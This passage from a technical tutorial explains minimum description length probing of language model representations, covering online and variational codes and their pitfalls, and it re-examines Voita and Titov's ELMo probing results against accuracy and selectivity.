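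Griffiths and Musolesi trained the word vectors at layer 0 along with the probe, so the models were not completely frozen. They allowed this because the marker that separates the question from the sentence was new to the models. When they probed individual layers without adjusting the word vectors, F1 across the four models was between 10 and 26, although those probes had only 500 training examples.

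For a decoder-only model, the most defensible default is to keep the causal mask and build the span vector from all the span's tokens, or at least include the last one. In "is a global brand", the first token's vector contains nothing about "brand", but the last token's vector can include information from the whole phrase. If the question concerns words after the span, a second run on a copy of the model adapted to work without the mask can estimate what information the mask blocks, as long as both runs include the lexical baseline.

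## Computing the description length of labels

A codelength is the length, in bits, of an imagined message. Alice has n vectors, x₁ to xₙ, and their labels, y₁ to yₙ. Bob has the same vectors in the same order but no labels, and Alice must send him the labels without error. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, she needs few bits, because Bob can work out most of the labels himself. In a probing experiment, the researcher calculates how many bits the message would take without actually building it.

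### From probabilities to bits

Alice needs a code that gives each label a string of zeros and ones. Bob has to know where one string ends and the next begins, so no string may be the beginning of another. For the toy corpus of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 work. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits equal −log₂ of the tags' probabilities.

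This match holds in general. In any code of this kind, the string lengths ℓ obey the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, so a shorter string for one label forces longer strings for others, just as raising one label's probability lowers others because the total must be one. Conversely, any set of probabilities has a code with string lengths of −log₂ p, apart from rounding. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses this link to translate statements about compression into statements about prediction and back.

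A probe's output probabilities therefore supply a code for each vector. If Alice and Bob have the same probe, the labels cost

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label with a probability of 0.9 has an ideal code length of 0.15 bits, but Alice can't send a fraction of a bit. She therefore encodes all n labels together as one string, which is at most one bit longer than the sum of their ideal lengths. That sum, L, equals the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by n, so ordinary training already reduces it.

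### Paying for the probe

The formula assumes that Bob has the trained probe. He can't train it himself without the labels, and if Alice sends it without counting its bits, she can cheat by storing the labels in its weights. A large probe can memorise even completely random labels, which brings its cross-entropy, and so the length of the message, close to zero.

If labels are uniformly random, a code whose length includes the model's weights can almost never compress them by much. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that the chance of any given code saving more than 21 bits over uniform guessing is less than one in a million, however large the dataset.

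Sending every weight as a 32-bit number would take so many bits that every probe would look useless. For BERT-base, the first projection of the edge probing classifier has about 197,000 weights per span, or 6.3 million bits. Without any probe, Alice could send the 6,851 training labels of the relation classification task, which has 19 classes, in about 29,000 bits. The online code avoids the problem by never sending the weights, and the variational code sends them only as precisely as the labels require.

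### The uniform code and compression

With no probe at all, Alice can give each of K classes the same probability, 1/K. This is the uniform code, and it costs n log₂ K bits. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the measured one:

compression = n log₂ K / L

A compression of 1 means that using the vectors and the probe did not shorten the description of the labels. Blier and Ollivier report the inverse, which they call the "compression ratio", so their basic online code's ratio of 0.27 on the image dataset CIFAR-10 corresponds to a compression of 3.7 here.

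A probe can reach a compression above 1 without using any information from the vectors. If 90 per cent of the pairs in a coreference dataset are negative, a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies needs 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, a compression of 2.1. Reporting the codelength obtained from the class frequencies alongside the uniform codelength helps, especially for tasks with unbalanced labels.

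Proto-roles need a different uniform code because several labels can be correct at once. Each edge has 18 yes-or-no properties, so the uniform code uses 18 bits per edge, and the codelength is the sum of the binary cross-entropies. Voita and Titov left out proto-roles and replaced the original sigmoid outputs with a softmax for the other edge probing tasks.

### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. They then process the data in portions.

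1. Alice sends the labels of the first portion with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They have the same data, procedure and seed, so they get the same probe.
3. Alice codes the next portion with this probe, and Bob decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the larger set of labels until none are left.

Let t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n be the points where the portions end, and let θᵢ be the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The codelength is

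L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the portion from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Each probe is scored only on labels that it has not seen. Blier and Ollivier's printed formula starts the outer sum at 0 and so charges for the first portion twice, although the algorithm in their appendix charges for it once.

The sum is a real codelength because the probes together define one probability distribution over whole sequences of labels. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it, and the probes supply these probabilities. At each step they sum to one over the possible labels, so the products sum to one over all possible sequences, and the Kraft inequality guarantees a matching code. Grünwald and Roos compare the procedure to a form of cross-validation in which the probe always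 predicts later data from earlier data.

Voita and Titov divide the data into eleven portions. The first ends at 0.1 per cent of the dataset, and each later endpoint is about twice the one before, up to 50 and finally 100 per cent. This spacing makes sense because a probe changes quickly when it has few examples and slowly when it has many. The last portion contains half of all the labels, and a probe trained on the other half codes them.

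A portion can be as small as a single label. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses single-label portions to test methods that mark which input words influenced a model's answer. The probe receives the scores of the few highest-scoring words and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. The paper reports bits per label, and dividing log₂ K by this number gives the compression.

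### A worked example

Suppose a task has 1,000 labels in four classes, and the portions end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the first portion takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label for every layer. After that, the probes on layer A learn faster than those on layer B.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A, bits per label | A, bits | B, bits per label | B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
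| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.8 | 80 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | | | 560 | | 740 |

The uniform code needs 2,000 bits, so compression is 2,000/560 = 3.57 for layer A and 2,000/740 = 2.70 for layer B. Both layers end at the same loss of 0.3 bits, so the last row alone shows no difference between them. The 180-bit difference between the totals comes entirely from the second and third portions, where the probes on layer B needed more examples to reach the same quality.

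The result depends on having portions in the range where the layers differ. With only two portions, ending at 400 and 1,000, Alice would send 400 labels at 2 bits each and 600 at 0.3 bits each. The total would be 980 bits for both layers.

### The implied cost of the probe

The online total doesn't show separately what Bob paid to learn the probe. Voita and Titov estimate this by training one more probe on all n labels and subtracting its cross-entropy on those labels, L_full, from the total:

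implied model cost = L_online − L_full

L_full is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob has the final probe, trained on all the data, from the start. If that probe reaches 0.25 bits per label on both layers, L_full is 250 bits for each, and the implied code length of the probe is 310 bits for layer A and 490 for layer B.

Two papers from 2026 subtract different losses. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the final model's loss on new examples, multiplied by n. If this loss is 0.3 bits in the example, the differences become 260 and 440 bits. The choice matters most when a probe memorises its labels. For 1,000 uniformly random labels in four classes, the online total is at least about 2,000 bits. A probe that has memorised them has a training loss near zero, so subtracting this loss leaves about 2,000 bits.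 On new random labels, a well-calibrated probe still has a loss of 2 bits per label, so subtracting the test loss leaves about zero. The training loss suits measuring how much the probe had to store, while the test loss suits measuring how much it learned that carries over to new text.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the model cost as the area below the curve of loss against examples and above the final loss. For layer A in the table, where the final loss is 0.3, this area is 1.7 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 260 bits, the same result as the subtraction.

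Why this difference should measure the size of a model was unclear for years, since Alice spends every bit on a label and none on a weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of the claim. Under one condition, the difference between the online codelength and the final training loss satisfies, on average,

E[L_online − L_full] ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y)

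Here X and Y are all the inputs and labels, θ is the trained weights, and H is entropy. The first term measures how much the weights vary when the labels could have been different. Subtracting the second term removes variation that comes only from sources such as random seeds, which leaves the number of bits the weights carry about the labels. So the implied cost is an upper bound on a description length of the weights, but only on average and only for weights produced by that training procedure.

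The condition is that someone who knew only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure would give the training labels no more probability than the trained model does. It tends to hold when the model fits its training data nearly perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails when the model fits badly or memorises so heavily that its weights almost reveal the labels.

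Yang and colleagues tested the measure on image classifiers. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, it correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. On CIFAR-100, three of the 99 networks had a negative implied cost, which is impossible for a description length. All three had fitted their training data badly, with accuracy below 25 per cent, and a negative value is a clear sign of underfitting. A small linear probe on an uninformative layer can easily underfit too, and a large probe on a control task may memorise too much. The theorem does not justify the estimate for these probes, so their implied cost is a rough guide at best. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise calls the subtraction practically useful but not rigorous, and adds that the estimate gets more accurate as the training settings improve.

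Counting a probe's weights is a poor way to estimate how much it adds to the description length. For simple statistical models with k parameters and n examples, Grünwald and Roos give a length of about (k/2) log₂ n bits for the model, plus a constant. A linear probe with four labels on 768-dimensional vectors has 3,076 weights, so with 1,000 examples the formula gives about 15,300 bits, more than seven times the length of the uniform code. The formula assumes far more data than parameters. It also does not account for early stopping and other features of neural network training that keep a probe simpler than its size suggests.

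### The variational code

The length of the variational code directly includes the bits needed to describe the weights. The code builds on a two-part code, in which Alice first sends the weights θ and then uses them to encode the labels. Before seeing any labels, she and Bob agree on a prior α(θ), a probability distribution over weights. If each of the m weights has precision ε, sending them takes −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) bits.

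Consider one weight with a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Sending the value 1.000 to three decimal places takes about 12 bits. Many weights don't need such precision, because the probe would predict about as well with 0.8 or 1.3. In the variational code Alice therefore trains a distribution β(θ) over the weights, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation for each weight. The codelength is

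L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over weights θ drawn from β. It measures how far the trained distribution β has moved from the prior α, and it gives the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

If a weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is standard normal, encoding the weight takes (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2) bits. A weight that stays at μ = 0 and σ = 1 takes 0 bits. With μ = 1, it takes 1.2 bits at σ = 0.5 and 6.6 bits at σ = 0.01. Less precise weights take fewer bits, but they make the predictions noisier, so the labels take more bits. Training minimises the total, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the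 labels than it adds for the weight.

The bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993, explains how Alice can send a weight to three decimal places while adding only about one bit to the description length. Alice uses a string of random bits to pick particular weights from β. She sends the weights at full precision and then the labels. Bob now has all the labels, so he can run the same training and find β himself. From β and the weights, he can reconstruct the random bits she used. If those bits were part of another message that Alice wanted to send anyway, she can deduct their length from the total.

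In the example with σ = 0.5, sending a draw of exactly 1.000 takes 12.0 bits and returns 10.3, for a net of 1.7 bits. The average net over all draws is 1.2 bits, which matches the formula. The precision ε affects the bits sent and the bits returned equally, so it cancels.

L_var is the negative of the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference, so existing software can compute it. The total will be too large if β comes from a family of distributions that fits the true posterior badly, or if β is poorly optimised. Blier and Ollivier saw this on CIFAR-10 images, where the best variational codelength was 89,000 bits, compared with 45,300 for the best online code and 166,000 for the uniform code. They could not explain why the variational code was so long. Voita and Titov got similar totals from the two codes for probes on ELMo, and suspect that the particular variational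 method Blier and Ollivier used caused the earlier gap.

The experimenter must also choose a prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls this choice seemingly arbitrary and proves that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for transformer encoders. The proof concerns whole transformers, so it doesn't show which prior to use for a small probe.

### Pruning with Bayesian compression

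Voita and Titov compute the variational code with a method that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling developed in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) to make networks smaller and faster. The prior gives a shared scale to all the weights that carry one neuron's output to the next layer, and it strongly favours scales near zero. If a neuron saves fewer bits in encoding the labels than are needed to describe it, training leaves its scale small and noisy, and the researcher can remove the neuron with all its connections.

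Whether a neuron is removed depends on the ratio of the variance of its scale to the square of the scale's mean. Louizos and colleagues set the threshold by inspection, because the neurons usually form two well-separated groups. In a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, the method kept 278 inputs, 98 neurons in the first hidden layer and 13 in the second. The error rate rose from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. In a probe, the number of surviving neurons is a second, more concrete indication of how complicated a rule the labels require.

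The pruned probe and the codelength are separate results, however. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that Bayesian compression ends with one fixed set of weights and isn't designed to reach the length given by the KL term. This matters for storing a small network, but a probing experiment needs only the theoretical length.

Louizos and colleagues offer two priors. The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. It therefore doesn't strictly define a code, and the KL term is fixed only up to an additive constant. If every layer gets the same probe, this constant cancels in the difference between two layers' codelengths, but not in a ratio such as compression. The other prior, based on the half-Cauchy distribution, is proper.

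The variational code takes more work to set up than the online code. The probe needs Bayesian layers, and Voita and Titov trained it for 200 epochs without lowering the learning rate, because pruning takes a long time. Louizos and colleagues also recommend a warm-up that gradually phases in the KL term. The reported codelength has to include this term at full weight, counted once for the whole dataset. A common mistake is to add the full KL term to a loss averaged over examples, which effectively multiplies its weight by the number of examples and prunes almost everything.

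### Order and size of the portions

The online codelength depends on the order of the examples. If a corpus puts news articles first and telephone conversations last, the probe trains on one kind of text and then has to code another. A loss that rises from one portion to the next is a sign of this. Random shuffling solves most of the problem. Donoway and colleagues note that with shuffled data, the order adds noise but doesn't change the expected total codelength. They recommend using the same order in every run of a comparison, or averaging over several orders.

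In edge probing, shuffling sentences is safer than shuffling individual edges, because two edges from one sentence often share tokens, and in coreference they may share a whole span. If one edge is in the training data and the other is in the next portion, the probe can exploit a vector it was trained on, which lowers the codelength even if the labels are no easier to extract from the representations.

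The size of the first portion limits the compression ratio, because its labels are encoded at the uniform rate. In the worked example, the first portion contains a tenth of the labels, so even a perfect probe could not achieve a ratio above 10. Voita and Titov use a first portion of 0.1 per cent, which raises the limit to 1,000.

A very small first portion causes trouble on small datasets. For part-of-speech tagging on OntoNotes, a first portion of 0.1 per cent contains about 2,070 labels. For relation classification, which has 19 classes, it contains seven, so the first probe is trained on no examples of most classes. Grünwald and Roos describe the extreme case. If a coin lands heads ten times and the predictor uses the observed frequency, it gives tails a probability of zero, and encoding the first tail takes infinitely many bits. They smooth the estimate by adding half a count to each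 outcome, after which encoding the first tail takes 4.5 bits. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a probe trained for long on seven examples can give one close to it.

The first portion of a small dataset is therefore better chosen by number of labels than by percentage, with a few examples per class as a sensible minimum. Every layer should use the same portions, so that the first adds the same number of bits to each layer's description length and doesn't affect their ranking.

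### Overconfident probes

A large probe trained on a small portion often gives high probability to wrong labels. In the second portion of the worked example, ten confident mistakes at about ten bits each would add 100 bits to layer A's codelength, more than the 80 bits needed to encode the whole portion. An overconfident probe can therefore have a much longer codelength while its accuracy looks normal.

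A portion that takes more than log₂ K bits per label signals a problem, because the uniform code would have used fewer. The excess bits also stay in the running total. Blier and Ollivier's largest network on CIFAR-10 encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. This delay is known as the catch-up phenomenon.

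They solve this by letting Alice switch between predictors. For each portion, she tries the untrained probe and the probe saved after each training epoch, picks the one that gives the shortest code, and tells Bob which she picked. With ten options, this adds 3.3 bits per portion. Alice may look at the labels before choosing because the code length includes the bits that tell Bob her choice. On CIFAR-10, switching reduced the total code length from 45,300 to 34,900 bits. For the ten trained probes in Voita and Titov's schedule, this safeguard would add only 33 bits in all.

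### Stopping rules, seeds and tuning

Bob must be able to repeat every training decision, including when to stop. He cannot do this if Alice stops at the epoch with the lowest loss on the next portion, unless she also sends him that choice and counts its bits, as in switching. If she does not count them, the codelength is too low, because the labels she is about to send have influenced the probe that codes them.

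Voita and Titov stop training when the loss on a separate development set no longer improves. For edge probing, they replaced the original criterion, F1, with this loss, which suits a codelength computed from log probabilities. In their part-of-speech experiments, the development set has 40,117 labels, about 42 times as many as the first portion. Strictly, Bob would need those labels too, but the codelength doesn't include them. This omission favours the early probes, though it does so for every layer. A stricter method would set aside a fifth of the labels already sent and use them to decide when to stop.

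The choice of seed and probe settings adds very little to the description length. Choosing the best of ten settings for a layer adds only 3.3 bits, because Alice just has to say which one she used. But comparing layers is fair only if each one gets the same amount of tuning. A good default is to fix the settings, run at least three seeds per layer and report the spread, since a gap between two layers that is smaller than the spread between seeds is weak evidence that the layers differ.

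### Bits, nats and averages

Most deep learning libraries compute cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so the result is in nats and has to be divided by ln 2 (0.693) to give bits. Skipping this step inflates the compression score if the first portion and the uniform code are already in bits, as they usually are. In the worked example, layer A's 360 bits after the first portion would appear as 250, and its compression would rise from 3.57 to 4.45. Scoring a probe that gives all four classes equal probability is an easy way to check the units. The result should be 2.00 bits per label, and 1.39 means it is in nats.

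Libraries return the mean loss over a batch by default, but computing the codelength requires the sum over all labels. Averaging the batch means gives the wrong answer when the last batch is smaller than the rest. The edge probing classifier uses dropout, which must be off during scoring because its random noise would lengthen the code for every portion.

### Computing time and software

Training the ten probes for Voita and Titov's online code takes about as long as training one ordinary probe for the same number of epochs. Their training sets hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 50 per cent of the data, which adds up to almost exactly 100 per cent. Calculating the implied model codelength requires an eleventh probe trained on the full dataset, which doubles the time. Yang and colleagues save time by starting each network from the weights of the previous one. This is still a valid code, because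 Bob can do the same, but overfitting in an early probe may make later probes somewhat worse.

The language model has to process the text only once if the researcher saves the vectors. The vectors for a corpus of 950,000 tokens take up 2.9 gigabytes per layer, at 768 numbers per vector and 32 bits per number.

Voita and Titov published their code in the repository description-length-probing, which covers both codes and builds on the original control-task and edge-probing software. It is the natural starting point for repeating their experiments. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, maintains a Python package for description length probing called mdl. With any other probing software, the online code needs only a loop over the portions and a sum of the losses.

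## How codelength and accuracy compare in experiments

Voita and Titov ran two experiments on ELMo, which has context-free word vectors at layer 0 and two contextual layers above them. One experiment compares real labels with random ones, and the other compares a trained network with an untrained one. Earlier work had found accuracy hard to interpret in both comparisons. The main tables in their November 2020 conference paper have the same figures as those in their March preprint.

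### Real tags and random tags

The first experiment repeats Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, with 45 tags and 950,028 training labels. The probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. Its selectivity is very low, so it is a demanding test of whether codelength can separate the two tasks without tuning. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
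|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random control tags than on real tags. A layer 0 vector depends only on the word. That is enough to determine the control tag of any word seen in training, but not always its real tag, which can depend on context. The variational code is still longer for the control tags, at 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real tags, because the probe has to learn each word's random tag separately.

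Accuracy measures how well the probe predicts the labels after seeing all the training data, and codelength also reflects the effort needed to reach that performance. Voita and Titov are therefore a little harsh in calling codelength correct here and accuracy wrong. Their claim that the control codes are at least twice as long as the real ones holds for layers 1 and 2, where the ratio is between 5.4 and 6.2, but not for layer 0, where it is 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.

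Context roughly halves the codelength of the real tags, from 163 kilobits at layer 0 to 85 at layer 1. The improvement is just as clear in accuracy when expressed as an error rate, which falls from 6.3 to 2.5 per cent. Codelength shows a clearer difference between the two contextual layers. Layer 2 needs about a fifth more bits than layer 1 with either code, but its error rate is 2.7 per cent, close to layer 1's 2.5.

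The printed compression scores can be reproduced only if a kilobit is 1,024 bits. The uniform code needs 950,028 × log₂ 45 ≈ 5.22 million bits, or 5,095 kilobits. Dividing this by the 85 kilobits for the real tags at layer 1 gives 59.9, which matches the printed 59.76 apart from rounding. Kilobits of 1,000 bits would give 61.4. At layer 1, the real tags take about 0.09 bits per label and the control tags 0.51, compared with 5.49 for the uniform code.

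The online code is 6 to 17 per cent longer than the variational code throughout the table. Part of the gap comes from the first portion of the data, which Alice sends without a probe. That portion takes about 5 kilobits, nearly half of the 11-kilobit difference for the real tags at layer 1.

### The size of the pruned probes

The variational method also removes neurons that don't save enough bits. The last column below gives the number of connections that remain, including those to the 45 outputs.

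| Layer | Tags | Inputs kept | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,069,000 |
| 0 | Real | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,000 |
| 0 | Control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | Real | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,000 |
| 1 | Control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | Real | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,000 |
| 2 | Control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 421,000 |

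At every layer, the pruned probe keeps about seven times as many connections for the control task as for the real task. Voita and Titov present pruning as an automatic replacement for choosing the probe's size by hand. However, a smaller probe also works, since the one Hewitt and Liang picked by hand had a single hidden layer of 10 units and was almost as accurate.

Probe size alone is also a poor way to rank layers. The smallest probe in the table is the one for the real tags at layer 0, where the codelength is nearly twice that at layer 1. A small probe is enough at layer 0 because the vectors contain little more to extract, and the remaining uncertainty means the labels take more bits to encode.

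### Ten probe settings and five seeds

To see how much the probe's design matters, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. These are the ranges over the ten settings.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
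| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 159–163 | 254–336 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 82–85 | 468–648 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 99–103 | 611–875 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task than on the real tags in eight of the ten settings, the exceptions being the two probes with 50 units. Codelength is shorter for the real tags in all ten. This is the best evidence that codelength can distinguish a linguistic task from a memorising task without a search for the right probe. In a plain-language account of the work, Voita (2020) advises against that search because a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not be sensible for other tasks.

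Codelength and accuracy both vary little across the ten probe settings on the real tags and a lot on the control tags, where the online code at layer 1 ranges from 477 to 790 kilobits. This qualifies the claim that codelength is stable while accuracy is not. The pruned probes suggest a reason: at layer 1, the real tags need about 50 neurons per hidden layer, which even the narrowest probe has, while the control tags need more than 250. Consistent with this, the variational code for the control tags stays at about 470 kilobits down to a width of 250 and rises below that. The ten settings vary only width and depth, not learning rate, and include no linear probe.

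Accuracy, like codelength, ranks layer 1 above layer 2 in all ten settings, but its ranking depends on the random seed. With seed 1, layer 1 leads by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with seed 0, layer 2 leads by 97.48% to 97.38%. On the test set of 56,684 words, these leads are about 96 and 57 words. The layers' codelengths were well separated for all five seeds, so a single run would have been enough to rank the layers by codelength, while ranking them by accuracy would require averaging several runs.

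### Trained and random networks on seven tasks

The second experiment uses seven edge probing tasks and a version of ELMo trained on a smaller corpus, the Billion Word Benchmark. The untrained network has random matrices above ELMo's trained word vectors, as in the random baseline of Tenney and colleagues. Each cell below gives the results for layer 0, the random layer 1 and the trained layer 1, in that order.

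| Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 483 / 273 / 209 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,181 / 877 / 603 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 158 / 103 / 80 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 / 93.5 / 95.0 | 40 / 34 / 27 | 40 / 35 / 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 411 / 306 / 228 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
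| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 57.4 / 54.5 / 50.3 | 60 / 65 / 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 / 69.1 / 75.2 | 11.5 / 9.7 / 8.0 | 15.9 / 11.8 / 8.8 |

On every task, both codes are shorter and accuracy is higher for the trained layer 1 than for the random one, so codelength and accuracy lead to the same conclusion in this comparison. Codelength also doesn't make the contrast sharper. On part of speech, the random layer has nearly twice the error rate of the trained one (4.3 against 2.2 per cent), while its codelength is 1.3 times as long in the variational code and 1.5 times in the online code. On all seven tasks, the ratio of error rates is larger than the ratio of variational codelengths.

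Voita and Titov also conclude that learned weights matter more than random mixing, because they report that the random network's compression is closer to layer 0's than to the trained network's on all tasks. With the variational code, this does not hold for two tasks. The random layer's compression on part of speech is 41.4, which is closer to the trained layer's 54.0 than to layer 0's 23.4. On dependencies it is 10.8, which is slightly closer to the trained layer's 14.0 than to layer 0's 7.1.

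The random layer's share of the gain also depends on the unit. On part of speech, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits compared with layer 0 in the online code, and the random layer saves 168, or 62 per cent as much. In compression, its share is only 41 per cent. Compression has the codelength in its denominator, so each further kilobit saved raises it by more than the one before, which makes kilobits the safer unit for dividing up a gain.

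Coreference is an exception to another of their claims, that random contextual vectors are better than context-free ones under both codes. Its online codelength is 65 kilobits with the random layer and 60 with the context-free layer 0.

The two random layers have almost identical codelengths on every task, while the two trained layers differ. Voita and Titov take this as a sign that the training objective determines how representations change from layer to layer. Pruned probe sizes differed clearly between real and control tags, but they hardly differ between the trained and random networks. For constituents, the probe on layer 1 keeps 53 and 227 hidden neurons with the trained network and 57 and 235 with the random one.

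### Where the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree and treat this as a sign of reliability. The codes give the same rankings throughout the first experiment, but in the second they differ on ELMo's layer 2 for three tasks.

| Task and measure | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 | Random layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, accuracy | 95.0 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| Entities, variational code | 27 | 30 | 34 |
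| Entities, online code | 27 | 26 | 35 |
| Relations, accuracy | 75.2 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| Relations, variational code | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Relations, online code | 8.8 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Coreference, accuracy | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Coreference, variational code | 50.3 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| Coreference, online code | 51 | 55 | 65 |

The paper's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks holds only for the variational code. With the online code, layer 2 is slightly better on entities and relations. Accuracy ranks the two layers the same way as the online code on all seven tasks, so only the variational code would have changed a conclusion drawn from accuracy. On coreference, the variational codelength is slightly longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random one, while the online codelength is 10 kilobits shorter.

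The results from the two codes differ more seriously for constituents. Layer 1 of the random network achieves 53 per cent of the trained layer's saving with the variational code but only 12 per cent with the online code.

The likely cause is how the probes were trained rather than how the bits were counted. Voita and Titov trained the variational probes for at least 200 epochs without dropout, and the standard probes with dropout and early stopping. On constituents from the random layer, the variational probe reached 81.4 per cent accuracy and the standard probe 77.6. Measured by the variational probe's accuracy, the random layer achieves 55 per cent of the gain from context, close to the 53 per cent measured by the variational codelength. Measured by the standard probe's accuracy, it achieves 16 per cent, close to the 12 per cent measured by the online codelength. Coreference fits this explanation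 too, since the variational probe was slightly less accurate on the trained layer 2 (90.3 per cent) than on the random one (90.5).

The online and variational codes aren't guaranteed to have the same length in theory either. Yang and colleagues describe a universal code as one nearly as short as the code from the best-fitting parameters in a family of models. Two codes designed this way can still exceed that length by different amounts, and the excess matters most when there are few labels. Relation classification has the fewest labels of the seven tasks, and its online code at layer 0 is 38 per cent longer than its variational code.

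The choice of code makes little difference when the gap is large, as it is between trained and random models on dependencies. But on relations, the two codes rank layers 1 and 2 in opposite orders, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 kilobits. Voita and Titov give results for several seeds only in the first experiment, so we can't tell whether gaps this small exceed the variation between seeds.

### Why selectivity gives a different ranking

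Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity for part of speech is higher at ELMo's layer 2 than at layer 1, both with a linear probe and with a probe with one hidden layer (8.8 against 4.5). Codelength is shorter at layer 1, so the two measures give opposite answers about which layer represents parts of speech better.

The conflict comes from subtracting the control task, not from switching to bits. Subtracting the real task's codelength from the control task's gives a version of selectivity measured in bits. With the variational code, it is 385 kilobits at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2; with the online code, it is 419 and 602. Voita and Titov's data thus reproduce Hewitt and Liang's ranking. Layer 2 scores higher because random tags are harder to learn there.

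Both results can be right because they concern different things. The codelength of the real tags measures how easily a probe can get them from a layer by any means, including recognising the word and recalling its usual tag. Selectivity is high when the tags are easy to predict and the words are hard to recognise. Someone choosing vectors for a part-of-speech tagger would want layer 1. Someone looking for information about word class that doesn't depend on word identity has some reason to prefer layer 2, but the evidence is indirect. It indicates that the probe relied less on recognising words at layer 2, which could be true even if that layer marked word class no more clearly than layer 1. Scoring the probes only on words absent from their training text would be a more direct test.

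Selectivity does not always favour layer 2. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for predicting which word each word depends on had a selectivity of 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2, although they describe layer 2 as more selective across all probes. Voita and Titov argue that tuning a probe for selectivity would not separate the layers, since accuracy stays at 97.3 and 97.0. But those two figures come from the default settings, so they don't show what tuning would achieve.

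*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) later combined the online code with a control task to probe Chronos, a time series model. Under its criterion, a selective probe should shorten the code for the real task but do no better than the uniform code on the control task. ELMo's control tags would fail this test because words recur with the same tags, and the variational code at layer 1 compresses those tags by a factor of 10.85. The criterion suits random labels without such a pattern.

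### Following a model through training

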